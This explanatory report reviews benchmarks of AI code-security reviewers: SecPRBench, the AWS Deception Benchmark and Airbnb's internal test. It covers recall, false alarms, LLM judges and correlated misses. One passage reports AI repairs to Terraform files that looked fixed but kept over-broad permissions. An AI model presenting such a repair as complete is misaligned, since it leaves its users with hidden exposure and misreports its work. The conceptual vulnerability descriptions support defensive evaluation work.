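Wasmtime runs programs in WebAssembly, a compact code format, and is supposed to keep them isolated from the rest of the machine. These programs store references to functions and other items in tables, and the table.fill instruction writes the same value into a range of table entries. A program can define its own tables and import others, so there are two ways to number them, one that includes every table and one that includes only those the program defines.

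A developer changed the function behind table.fill so that it expected a number from the shorter list, which leaves out imported tables. Winch, one of Wasmtime's two compilers, kept sending numbers from the full list. Suppose a program imports one table and defines two, A and B. In the full list, the imported table is 0, A is 1 and B is 2. In the shorter list, A is 0 and B is 1. When the program fills A, Winch sends 1 and Wasmtime changes B. When the program fills B, Winch sends 2, which doesn't exist in the shorter list, and Wasmtime crashes. A program with no imported tables would have worked normally, because the two lists would have been the same.

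According to NVD's *CVE-2026-34946 Detail*, an attacker could use the flaw only to crash Wasmtime or make it change the wrong table, and its severity score is 5.9 out of 10. The diff contains the edited function but not the unchanged Winch code that calls it, so a reviewer has to open another file to confirm the mismatch.

In SecPRBench, the reviewer receives the diff, the commit message and the whole repository as it stood after the change. It has an hour to search and read the code in an isolated container. It has no project history and no internet access except to the model provider, so it can't find answers through web searches or history lookups, as Claude Code did in Le and colleagues' tests. The reviewer is not told whether the change is flawed.

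*Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (Bytecode Alliance, 2026) reports that Wasmtime's maintainers found this flaw and ten others in a three-week search using tools based on language models. This points to a bias in the benchmark, which can include only flaws that somebody has found and disclosed. If language models found many of them, the benchmark will favour flaws that language models are good at finding, and recall may be lower on the flaws still hidden in these projects. Recall on honest mistakes like this one also does not carry over to changes written to mislead the reviewer.

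### What counts as finding the flaw

No test program can check a written explanation, so Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The model receives the reference explanation, the reviewer's findings and an excerpt of the change. It first lists three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones nearby, such as what triggers it and which check is missing. It then looks for a finding that meets them and confirms that the flaw is present in the code under review. In the Wasmtime case, a finding gets credit if it explains that the mismatched numbering leads to the wrong table, but not if it only gives a general warning that the same call might go out of bounds.

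Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight reviewers, so it graded its own work. To check for favouritism, the researchers had an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same reports. Opus 5.5's grading gave itself one more success than Sonnet's did and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 sol eight more, so there is no sign that Opus 5.5 favoured itself.

The two judges agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports, but both models come from the same developer, which weakens their agreement as evidence of accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models are more likely to make the same mistakes. As a better check, the researchers, with help from a language model, examined 25 randomly chosen reports on which the judges agreed and found every verdict right. With a sample that small, the judges could still be wrong together on as many as 11% of such reports.

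SecPRBench has no measure of precision, even with the repaired companions. The judge never credited a reviewer with finding the original flaw in one of them, but this doesn't show that reviewers avoided false alarms. The judge gives credit only when the flaw is present, so a reviewer that wrongly reported the repaired flaw would also have received none. The companions do offer some indirect evidence that correct findings respond to the code. When a reviewer's only finding on the flawed change was correct, the reviewer reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong.

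### What the eight models found

The three GPT models ran in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool and the other five in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both are general coding harnesses, but their prompts differed somewhat. For example, the GPT models had to limit their findings to the changed files. The table's column for first findings gives a range because the judge's explanation did not always identify which finding earned the credit.

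| Model | Flaws found | Recall | First finding correct | Recall, memory errors | Recall, logic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 45–57% | 82.4% | 67.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 85.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 85.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
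| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 44–46% | 69.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 43–46% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 40.0% | 18.6% |

The top four models are statistically tied. In pairwise comparisons that counted only the flaws one model found and the other missed, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A team choosing among the four would do better to compare price and speed. Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes per review at an estimated cost of $0.44, while GLM 5.3 took about 21 minutes and cost $4.99.

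The gap between the top four models and the rest comes from the harder flaws. Of the flaws that at least six of the other seven models found, every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90%. Of the flaws that only one to three of the others found, the top four models each found 48% to 57%, the next three 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 5%. A benchmark of only easy flaws would have shown almost no difference among seven of the eight models.

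Each model reviewed each change only once, so the scores don't show how consistent a reviewer is. Chen and colleagues ran their own reviewer twice on 44 changes. Its decision on whether to block the change differed between runs in up to a quarter of cases, but it found the flaw in one run and missed it in the other in only about 7%.

Some models may also have seen the flaws or their fixes in training. For five models, Yang and colleagues could compare recall on flaws fixed before and after the model's training cutoff. After adjusting for the mix of projects and flaw types, four did 6.5 to 9.7 points worse on the later flaws, and GPT-6 sol did 2.6 points better. None of these differences is statistically clear. GPT-6 sol was the only one of the four leaders they could test this way. Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 have training data up to June 2026, which covers the whole benchmark, and GLM 5.3 has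 no documented cutoff.

A busy developer might read only the first finding in a review. For the four leading models, that finding describes the known flaw in only about half of the changes. In reports with several findings, including a correct one, the correct one came first 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random order. GPT-6 sol's recall is 20 points higher than GPT-5.6 sol's, but for a developer who reads only the first finding, the improvement is at most 13 points and may be zero.

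All eight models did worse on logic errors than on memory errors. In a memory error, a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, for example by using a block after releasing it. Logic errors include the missing identity check in the invoice example. Average recall was 73.1% on memory errors and 51.5% on logic errors. Part of the gap may be due to V8, which supplied about a third of the logic errors and had the lowest recall of any project. Outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 points, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

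### The right file with the wrong explanation

The eight models missed a flaw 779 times. In 68% of these misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. It reported nothing in 22% and only problems in other files in 9%. The models almost always opened the right file, but this is a weak achievement because the diff nearly always pointed to it.

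One such case is a nine-line change to curl that left a pointer to memory that curl would later release. If curl used the pointer after that, it could read whatever the memory then held. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four claimed that curl would never release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models described an ordinary logic bug. A developer who believed that the memory was never released might add code to release it, and the dangerous pointer would still be there.

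A wrong explanation can still be useful, however. GLM 5.3 traced the pointer to memory belonging to the connection, but reported this as a leak and a possible future hazard. Sonnet 4.6 gave this report credit and Opus 5.5 did not. The researchers agreed with Opus, but a developer who followed up the comment might well have found the flaw. Some of the 68% are near misses like this, but the researchers did not recheck the verdicts to count them.

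A looser scoring rule would still have been worse. If SecPRBench had given credit for any finding in the right file, average recall would have risen from 63% to about 88%, but the same rule would have credited 75% of the reviews of repaired code. Because the score would have changed so little once the flaw was fixed, it would have been poor evidence that the reviewer had found the flaw.

Chen and colleagues call a similar problem the gap between verdict and diagnosis. They tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 31 vulnerable changes. It blocked 24 of them but identified the vulnerability in only 16. In one case, a new feature let users resume a saved run of an AI agent by giving its number. The program did not check that the run belonged to the user's project, so a user with the number could read another project's conversation. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of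 an unrelated problem with how the interface displayed secrets. A developer could have fixed only that problem and then merged the change with the vulnerability still in it.

Most of CodeRabbit's failures involved something that wasn't in the diff. On 14 changes where the flaw was a missing check or other protection, it blocked nine but identified the flaw in only three. On seven changes where the evidence lay outside the edited files, it never identified the flaw. Giving an agent the whole repository doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent full access and tested it on three changes whose flaws were apparent only by comparison with similar code elsewhere. It blocked the change in four of six runs but never identified the flaw.

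Chen and colleagues also report that their own reviewer, PRGuard, identified 22 of the 31 flaws, but that comparison is less convincing because PRGuard had itself discovered 12 of them. CodeRabbit identified 4 of those 12, while PRGuard, using a different model from the one that discovered them, identified 10. Each reviewer identified 12 of the other 19. CodeRabbit blocked 14 of those 19, so its gap between verdict and diagnosis was small there. The gap exists, but its size on a typical set of changes is uncertain.

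Reviewers may give wrong explanations because they read the relevant code without recognising its importance. Li and colleagues built VulContextBench to study this. For each of their 111 changes that introduced a vulnerability, they marked the code a person would need to see to recognise it. GPT-5.5 identified the vulnerability in 27% of attempts with the diff alone and in 75% when it also had the marked code.

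The researchers then gave seven models the diff and the repository, and recorded which code each one opened and which it cited as evidence in its report. GPT-5.5 opened 73% of the marked code and cited 36%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 86% and cited 13%. All seven models cited less of the marked code than they opened, by 37 to 73 percentage points. They most often cited the flawed lines themselves, and least often cited the definitions and settings elsewhere in the project that those lines relied on.

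Opening a file shows little, since the models also opened a lot of irrelevant code. A short citation doesn't prove that a model misunderstood the flaw, either. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited only 14% of the marked code but correctly called 75% of the changes vulnerable, the second-best result. That doesn't prove it understood them, because all 111 changes were vulnerable and a model could have scored 100% by always answering "vulnerable". Still, the models did worse on flaws that involved more files, which is consistent with misunderstanding. Average recall was 70% when the explanation of a flaw involved a single file and 39% when it involved five or more. PrimeVul could hardly have revealed this because it focuses on single functions.

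### Two security harnesses with opposite effects

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a harness built for security review improves a model's results. They ran GPT-5.6 sol in OpenAI's Codex Security and Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Defending Code, a reference harness that developers can adapt.

Codex Security cost about five times as much as the general harness and lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%. Recall fell mainly because Codex Security reported less. With the general harness, the model found 31 flaws that it missed with Codex Security, and for 21 of these Codex Security reported nothing at all. OpenAI's *Scan code changes for security* describes a process that uses the repository to understand the change, but searches for problems only in the diff and the code directly supporting it. The process also includes a validation step, which may have removed some correct findings.

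This doesn't establish that Codex Security is the worse product. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI accepted fewer detections in return for fewer false alarms, and Codex Security may strike a similar balance. SecPRBench can't show whether Codex Security's findings were more often right. The SecPRBench researchers also switched off its ability to divide work among several agents and barred long builds and tests, so a team using other settings might get a different result.

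Defending Code had the opposite effect. On the 260 changes for which it completed both reviews, it raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5%. It found all ten race conditions, while no model in a general harness had found more than six. It also found six flaws that all eight models had missed.

These gains came with much longer reports. Defending Code produced 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for the same model in Claude Code, and the median cost rose from $0.35 to $3.65. It found 20 more of the known flaws, or one for about every 77 extra findings. Some of those extra findings may describe other real problems, but a developer would have to read them all to find out. For the six flaws that no model had found in a general harness, the correct finding was in a report of 14 to 32 findings. The upper estimate for first findings was 54.6% in both harnesses, so a developer who read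 only the first finding would have seen no clear benefit from the new one.

The choice of harness changed recall by about 8 points, twice the spread among the four leading models. A developer who quotes a model's SecPRBench score for a product with a different harness could be wrong by that much in either direction, perhaps more.

### Flaws that every reviewer misses

A team may add more AI reviewers to catch the flaws that one reviewer misses. If two reviewers each miss 25% of flaws, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given flaw is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. If a miss by one makes a miss by the other more likely, the chance is higher.

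SecPRBench makes it possible to test this assumption. Multiplying the miss rates of all eight models gives:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.00019

Out of 265 flaws, the eight models together should then have missed about 0.05, so almost certainly none, but they missed 23. The same calculation is also wrong for smaller groups.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, observed |
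|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol | 28 | 59 |
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 3.5 | 27 |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9 | 24 |
| All eight models | 0.05 | 23 |

Combining the first three reviewers is worthwhile, since together they found 90% of the flaws, while the best single model found 78%. The other five models added only four more flaws between them. Adding GPT-5.6 sol to its successor, GPT-6 sol, helps particularly little, because it found only four flaws that GPT-6 sol missed.

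Yang and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They calculate that independent reviewers would together miss fewer than one flaw on average, and suggest several possible reasons for the excess. Some flaws may be harder to find than others, the models may share training data, the judge may have made the same mistake about several reports, or the reference explanation may have been too hard to match. The data can't separate these reasons. The judge and the references are unlikely to explain the whole excess, because Defending Code earned credit for six of the 23.

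Differences in difficulty alone can produce a strong correlation between reviewers' misses. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of missing an easy flaw and a 45% chance of missing a hard one. Each reviewer then misses 25% overall. Two reviewers with nothing else in common will both miss 0.25% of the easy flaws and about 20% of the hard ones. That is about 10% of all flaws, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives about 6%.

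Shared training probably makes the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, as do more accurate models, so even the best available reviewers may miss similar things. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when reviewers share the same blind spots, their combined miss rate approaches that of a single reviewer. It applies the argument to a model reviewing code written by another model of the same family, since both may overlook the same problem, but SecPRBench did not test that situation.

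*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar result for ordinary bugs. Five models reviewed 150 code samples, and in 19 of them no model found anything. Repeated searches with the same kind of tool can also stop finding new flaws. Bytecode Alliance reports that the Wasmtime team found most of its eleven flaws in the first week and none after the second. That may mean few flaws were left, or only that the tools had found all they could.

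A team that wants to claim a low combined miss rate can test the claim by running all its reviewers on the same known flaws and counting those that none of them found. For the three leading models on SecPRBench, this gives a combined miss rate of about 10%, nearly eight times the 1.3% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates.

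## The AWS Deception Benchmark, false alarms and protections outside the code

SecPRBench measures how many flaws an AI reviewer misses, but not how often its warnings are wrong. The Deception Benchmark, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in September 2026, measures both. Its safe samples look dangerous. When AWS asked only for a verdict, ten of the twelve models called more than 80% of these samples vulnerable. Some are safe only because of a protection outside the code, such as a network setting that blocks the attack.

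### Two kinds of task

AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 types of weakness. AWS scores 9,695 of them. The model reads each sample and labels it vulnerable or safe. AWS's accuracy figures imply that about 52% of the scored samples are vulnerable, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

In 6,988 of the scored samples, a reviewer can tell from the code whether it is vulnerable. These samples come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small edit. For example, a web program might use a customer's input in a database query. The vulnerable version pastes the input into the command, so an attacker can add commands of their own. The safe version sends the input separately, as a value that the database never runs. Both versions pass a stranger's text to the database, so a model that checks only for that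 pattern will call both vulnerable.

The other 2,707 scored samples are "environment-gated", meaning the answer depends on where the code runs. Suppose the invoice program lets customers enter the web address of a logo, which the server then downloads. In an attack called server-side request forgery, someone could enter the address of an internal service instead and obtain data that outsiders can't reach. A network policy in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can block this attack by stopping the invoice program from connecting to internal services, so whether the code is vulnerable depends on whether such a policy is in place.

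At least one older benchmark measures whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms, although AWS calls its own the first to do so. The OWASP Benchmark, which *QASecClaw* (2026) uses to test a method for reducing false alarms, has 2,740 Java test cases, including safe programs that resemble vulnerable ones. Its answers are in a public file, however, so a model may have seen them in training. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked tasks. AWS publishes its samples without labels, and developers submit their model's answers for scoring. AWS also mixes in 5,127 unscored samples to make it harder to tune a model to the test.

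### False alarms and misses for twelve models

AWS tried two prompts on each model. The direct prompt asks for a verdict, and the proof-of-exploit prompt asks the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The table gives the false positive rate (FPR) and recall for each.

| Model | FPR, direct | Recall, direct | FPR, proof of exploit | Recall, proof of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
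| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 94.8% | 24.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 97.8% | 31.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 98.5% | 10.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 98.9% | 10.2% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 99.1% | 32.0% | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 98.7% | 63.6% | 87.6% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 98.8% | 45.2% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 99.9% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 100.0% | 22.4% | 73.7% |
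| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 99.8% | 32.5% | 83.6% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 100.0% | 49.3% | 79.4% |

AWS's minimum standard for production use is a false positive rate and a miss rate both below 10%. No model met both conditions with either prompt. GPT-5.4 came closest on false alarms, at 10.1%, but missed a third of the vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 missed only 7% but flagged 43% of the safe code.

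The high recall with the direct prompt means little, because nearly all the models flagged most of the safe code too. GPT-5.6 Sol had a recall of 99.1% here and 55.8% in SecPRBench, where it had to find the flaw in a real change and explain it.

In its announcement, AWS combines the two kinds of task in these figures and says only that the models did worse on the environment-gated samples. Those samples make up 28% of the scored set. For a rough estimate, assume that they also make up 28% of the safe samples and that every model flagged all of them. To reach the published rates, Opus 5 must then have flagged at least 19% of the safe code-level samples, and each of the other eleven models at least 65%. For those eleven, most of the false alarms therefore came from code that contained its own protection.

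### How selection and labelling affect the scores

Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* describes how AWS tested its samples on leading models, made samples harder when the models answered correctly, and left out those that stayed easy. This selection raises the false positive rate. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 out of 1,000 safe samples, a rate of 10%. If a benchmark keeps only those 100, the same model's false positive rate on it will be close to 100%. AWS's process was less crude because it used several models and rewrote some samples instead of only discarding them, but it also pushes the rate up.

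The selection seems to have depended mainly on the safe samples. If AWS had also removed every vulnerable sample that the models easily flagged, the models' recall with the direct prompt could hardly be 95% or more. AWS may have kept or dropped each pair as a whole, counting a pair as hard whenever the models got the safe sample wrong.

Selection also makes the ranking of models hard to interpret. AWS's announcement doesn't name the models AWS used to make the samples harder. Those models would score worse than equally good ones it didn't use, because AWS fitted the samples to their mistakes. With the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than either of its successors. The newer models may be more prone to false alarms in general, or AWS may have used them in the selection. Opus 5 could also be in the lead because AWS didn't use it in the selection.

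The labels look much more reliable than those in BigVul. According to AWS, several reviewers examined each label without seeing one another's answers or the original reasoning. Disputes went to a further review, and people dealt with the ones that remained. AWS moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored set instead of correcting them, and repeated the process until reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples. People then checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors. With only 100 checked, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, but so few wrong labels can't explain false positive rates of 80% or 90%.

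Moving disputed samples out of the scored set also removes borderline code that competent reviewers would disagree about. This probably makes the benchmark somewhat easier. It also makes the scores weak evidence of how models handle the unclear cases that a team will meet in its own code.

### One pass without a harness

AWS gave each model a single pass to measure its understanding of code, which a harness with many steps can hide. It also argues that extra steps help attackers more than defenders. An agent that thinks it has found an attack can run it to see whether it works, but no such test can confirm that code is safe. On this view, another pass by a defender only repeats the same judgement.

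Deployed reviewers, however, use a harness, and OpenAI's reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it had tools than when it had only the diff. *OpenAnt* describes a system that challenges each suspected flaw and then tests it on running code. AWS did not measure systems like these, and Help Net Security cautions against treating AWS's results as a direct measure of complete security products.

AWS's results also suggest that a single pass is a poor measure of what a model understands. When AWS asked for proof of an exploit, Llama 3.3's false positive rate fell from 84% to 10%, and all twelve models became more accurate. The new prompt can't have taught them anything about security. Part of the gain may come from reluctance to report, since a model that flags nearly everything becomes more accurate by flagging less. But the direct score can't be a fixed property of the model if rewording the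 prompt changes the results this much.

The label checks are another reason to doubt AWS's argument. AWS says that both language models and people checked the labels, and with this many samples, the models probably did most of the work. If so, some arrangement of models can evidently classify these samples correctly, even though a single pass usually fails.

Repeated passes can also remove some noise. Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, ran five AI configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. All five runs produced 134 of the 158 distinct findings that matched its own scanner's list, but only 22 of the 161 that didn't. Keeping only the findings that appeared every time would have raised the share of matches from 50% to 86%, but lost 15% of the matches. An unmatched finding isn't necessarily false, though, and the security newsletter tl;dr sec objected that a scanner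 will do well on small programs it has already been tested on. Repetition also can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, and AWS's selection probably favoured such mistakes.

AWS's argument is more convincing for the environment-gated samples. The models flagged the code even though the network policy was beside it, so a harness that only fetched the policy would not have helped. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with code that models opened but did not cite. A harness could help more by trying the attack in a copy of the deployment, although one failed attempt wouldn't prove that every version of the attack fails.

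### False alarms among 1,000 changes

In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 20 of them vulnerable, the reviewer reported 15 real flaws and 98 false ones, so its precision was 15 / 113, or about 13%. With the same 75% recall and 10% false positive rate, it would report 375 real flaws and 50 false ones on a balanced test of 500 vulnerable and 500 safe changes, a precision of 88%. The only difference is the prevalence. With prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

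precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

The next table repeats the calculation with some of AWS's rates. These rows are only illustrations, because AWS deliberately chose samples that are harder than most real changes.

| Reviewer | Real flaws reported | False alarms | Precision, 2% vulnerable | Precision, 50% vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 15 | 98 | 13% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 13 | 99 | 12% | 87% |
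| Claude Opus 5, direct | 19 | 407 | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 20 | 907 | 2% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's warnings would be almost useless here, because a change it flagged would be hardly more likely to be vulnerable than one picked at random.

The results would be better if few safe changes looked dangerous. If one in ten did, and Opus 5 flagged 41.5% of those and none of the others, it would raise about 41 false alarms instead of 407, and its precision would be 32% instead of 4%. The benchmark can't show which precision is closer to what a given team would see, so the team has to run the reviewer on its own changes and count the false alarms.

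In this example, even a reviewer that just met AWS's minimum for production use, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, would report 18 real flaws and 98 false ones, so about five out of six reports would be wrong. A reviewer with 75% recall would need a false positive rate of about 1.5% for half of its reports to be right.

Older results show that a tool with respectable recall can still produce mostly false alarms. *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes a test on 120 known Java vulnerabilities. A small language model inside a detection system called IRIS found 52, nearly as many as GPT-4 in the same system (55) and far more than the static analyser CodeQL (27). But the small model had a false-discovery rate of 95.4%, or about 21 false reports for every correct one.

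### How false alarms weaken security

False alarms waste time, and they can also leave real flaws in the software. Suppose the team has time to check only 50 reports and can't tell in advance which are real. With the reviewer from the worked example, it would check 50 of 113 reports and confirm about seven of the 20 flaws. With Opus 5's rates from the direct prompt, it would check 50 of 426 reports and confirm about two, so Opus 5 would protect the software less despite its higher recall. Ranking the reports well would reduce the damage, but the Deception Benchmark doesn't test ranking.

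Developers may also stop taking the reports seriously. *Closing the Gap* (2024) studied how developers used DeepVulGuard, an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities while they write code. Only 53% trusted its warnings, and 30% said they had lost trust after frequent false alarms. The tool is old, and the figures measure developers' opinions rather than the flaws they missed, but a developer who distrusts a tool is likely to spend less time on its next warning.

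Language models can also make a false report look convincing, and a person may need as long to reject such a report as to confirm a real one. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) proposes a benchmark for the systems that sort incoming reports. It would mix reports of verified vulnerabilities with fluent reports of attacks that can't happen. Readers would first rate the false reports to check that they were well written.

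Teams therefore filter reports before developers see them, which can remove true reports as well as false ones. The proof-of-exploit prompt acts as such a filter. At GPT-5.4's rates, it would cut the false alarms on the 1,000 changes from about 794 to 99, but it would also cut the real flaws reported from about 20 to 13. A plain instruction to avoid false alarms, such as the one Airbnb used when it tested reviewers on its own past vulnerabilities, can have a similar effect.

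A developer who checks a false alarm can record it, but nobody sees a true report that the filter has removed. A team that judges its filter only by the number of false alarms will therefore think the filter is improving even as it discards reports of real flaws. To avoid this, the team can run the filter on known vulnerabilities and have someone read a random sample of the reports it removes.

### Protections outside the code

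Risse and colleagues argued that a single function is rarely enough to judge whether code is vulnerable, and the environment-gated samples show that even the whole program may not be enough. The logo downloader is vulnerable in one deployment and safe in another, so a reviewer that sees only its code and always gives a definite answer will be wrong about one of them. This also happens in practice, as some of the false alarms in *Closing the Gap* were for code that the surrounding program or the runtime environment already protected.

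The AWS Deception Benchmark counts a warning about protected code as a false alarm, but a team might want that warning. If a network policy is the only thing that prevents an attack, fixing the code as well would give the team a second protection. The most useful report would be that the code is vulnerable unless a policy blocks internal connections. A benchmark that accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe" can't give credit for this answer.

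A protection outside the code can also disappear without any change to the program. Suppose an administrator loosens the network policy six months later so that the invoice program can reach a new internal tax service. An attacker may be able to use the logo downloader to reach that service too. No developer has edited the program, so its AI reviewer has nothing to review. A company that sells the program to others has a similar problem, because each customer chooses its own network settings.

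Some protections exist but don't work. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined AI repairs to Terraform files, in which teams describe their cloud setup as code, and identified ten repairs as deceptive. Nine still contained a permission that applied to every resource, and the tenth left a credential accessible. The researchers wrote a short script that checks the planned setup for such permissions, and it caught all nine. They designed the script around those cases, so its success rate on others is unknown, but a team can run a check like this automatically whenever someone changes the setup.

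A developer who calls code safe because of a network policy needs evidence about the policy as well as the code. The developer can test the policy directly by attempting a connection it should block from inside the deployment, and repeating the test whenever the settings change.

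## Airbnb's test on its own past vulnerabilities

A company can test an AI reviewer on past vulnerabilities in its own software. Two Airbnb engineers, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), did this with three models in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. GPT-5.5 did best on 40 pull requests that had each introduced a vulnerability, finding 21 of the vulnerabilities. When the models searched 49 older snapshots of the code instead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 35. With so few cases, most of the differences between the models could be due to chance. The records of how each model worked are at least as informative as the scores. For example, they show that Claude Opus 4.7 finished 12 of its 40 reviews without opening any files.

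### Flaws that public benchmarks don't contain

Public benchmarks mostly use open-source software. SecPRBench, on which Yang and colleagues measured recall of 32.5% to 78.1%, covers projects such as browsers and media libraries. A company's own web service can have different flaws. Suppose the invoice program runs on a framework that its company wrote, in which developers label each function with who may call it. If somebody forgets a label, or the framework ignores labels on certain requests, customers can read each other's invoices. No public dataset contains this framework, so a good public score doesn't show whether a reviewer understands its labels. Such a flaw also rarely gets a CVE entry, because the company fixes it on its own servers and customers have nothing to update.

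Public practice programs have a different problem. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) points out that models have probably seen these programs' code and published solutions in training, and that the programs' comments, variable names and even file names reveal the flaws. A model is much less likely to have trained on a company's private code.

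Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri drew on bug bounty reports, penetration tests and internal reports. Bug bounty reports come from outside researchers, whom a company pays for each flaw they find, and penetration tests are attacks that a company commissions from specialists. Each confirmed vulnerability had a ticket describing it and a pull request that fixed it, so the engineers could apply the rule that the vulnerability must be present in the code just before the fix and absent just after.

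Like SecPRBench, this set contains only flaws that somebody found and reported. It also leaves out flaws that a reviewer caught before the merge, because those never needed a ticket. Airbnb already runs an AI reviewer on its pull requests, so the set may contain too few of the flaws that such reviewers find easily, and recall measured on it may be an underestimate.

### The pull requests and the snapshots

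In the pull-request test, the reviewer sees the change that introduced a vulnerability as it would have looked before the merge. People had to confirm by hand that each of the 40 changes had introduced the vulnerability in question.

The snapshot test gives the reviewer the whole repository as it stood just before the fix. Nobody has to trace the change that introduced each flaw, so the set can grow faster. A language model read each ticket and checked whether it could detect the flaw before the fix and no longer detect it afterwards. The engineers kept only the 49 clear cases. This check is weaker than SecPRBench's replay of a proof of concept. It probably also made the test easier, because it removed flaws that a model couldn't recognise even when given a description.

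In both tests the reviewer could read files, list folders and search for file names, for up to 60 turns. It was not told whether the code contained a vulnerability. For the pull requests, it used the same prompt as Airbnb's live reviewer. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the ticket and judged whether a developer who acted on those findings would have substantially mitigated the vulnerability.

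### What 40 cases can establish

The table shows how many vulnerabilities each model found, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Pull requests (of 40) | Interval | Snapshots (of 49) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 (52.5%) | 37.5–67.1% | 30 (61.2%) | 47.2–73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 (32.5%) | 20.1–48.0% | 35 (71.4%) | 57.6–82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 8.7–32.0% | 18 (36.7%) | 24.7–50.7% |

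If the cases are a random sample of the flaws that matter, the confidence interval is roughly the range of true recall that fits the result. For GPT-5.5 on pull requests, it runs from 37.5% to 67.1%. A developer can conclude that GPT-5.5 with this prompt misses at least about a third of such flaws, so it can't be the only safeguard. The developer can't claim that it finds most of them, because the interval extends well below half. Of 20 vulnerable changes, about 7 to 13 could go through without a relevant warning.

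For a recall r measured on n cases, the interval extends to either side by approximately

2 × √[r(1 − r) / n].

With 40 cases and a recall near one half, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 cases. The formula covers only chance variation in which cases ended up in the test, so a biased set of cases or an inaccurate judge adds further error.

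Comparing models is harder still. For each of seven comparisons, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. But even with no real differences, seven independent comparisons would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one such result (1 − 0.95⁷). The engineers therefore divided 0.05 by seven to get a threshold of about 0.007. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on pull requests had a p-value below that, at 0.001. Its lead over Sonnet 4.6 had a p-value of 0.07.

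Their list omits the largest gap on the snapshots, Sonnet's 35 against Opus's 18. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for this difference, so it would have passed too. There is therefore good evidence that Opus did worse than the leading model in each test. The change of leader is much less certain, because Sonnet's lead over GPT-5.5 on the snapshots had a p-value of 0.29, and a direct test of whether the gap between the two models changed gives about 0.04.

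These calculations also don't account for all the models reviewing the same pull requests. GPT-5.5 found eight more vulnerabilities than Sonnet. A case-by-case comparison would give a p-value of 0.008 if Sonnet found none that GPT-5.5 missed, and about 0.23 if the two models found entirely different ones. A team that keeps its case-by-case results can run this better test.

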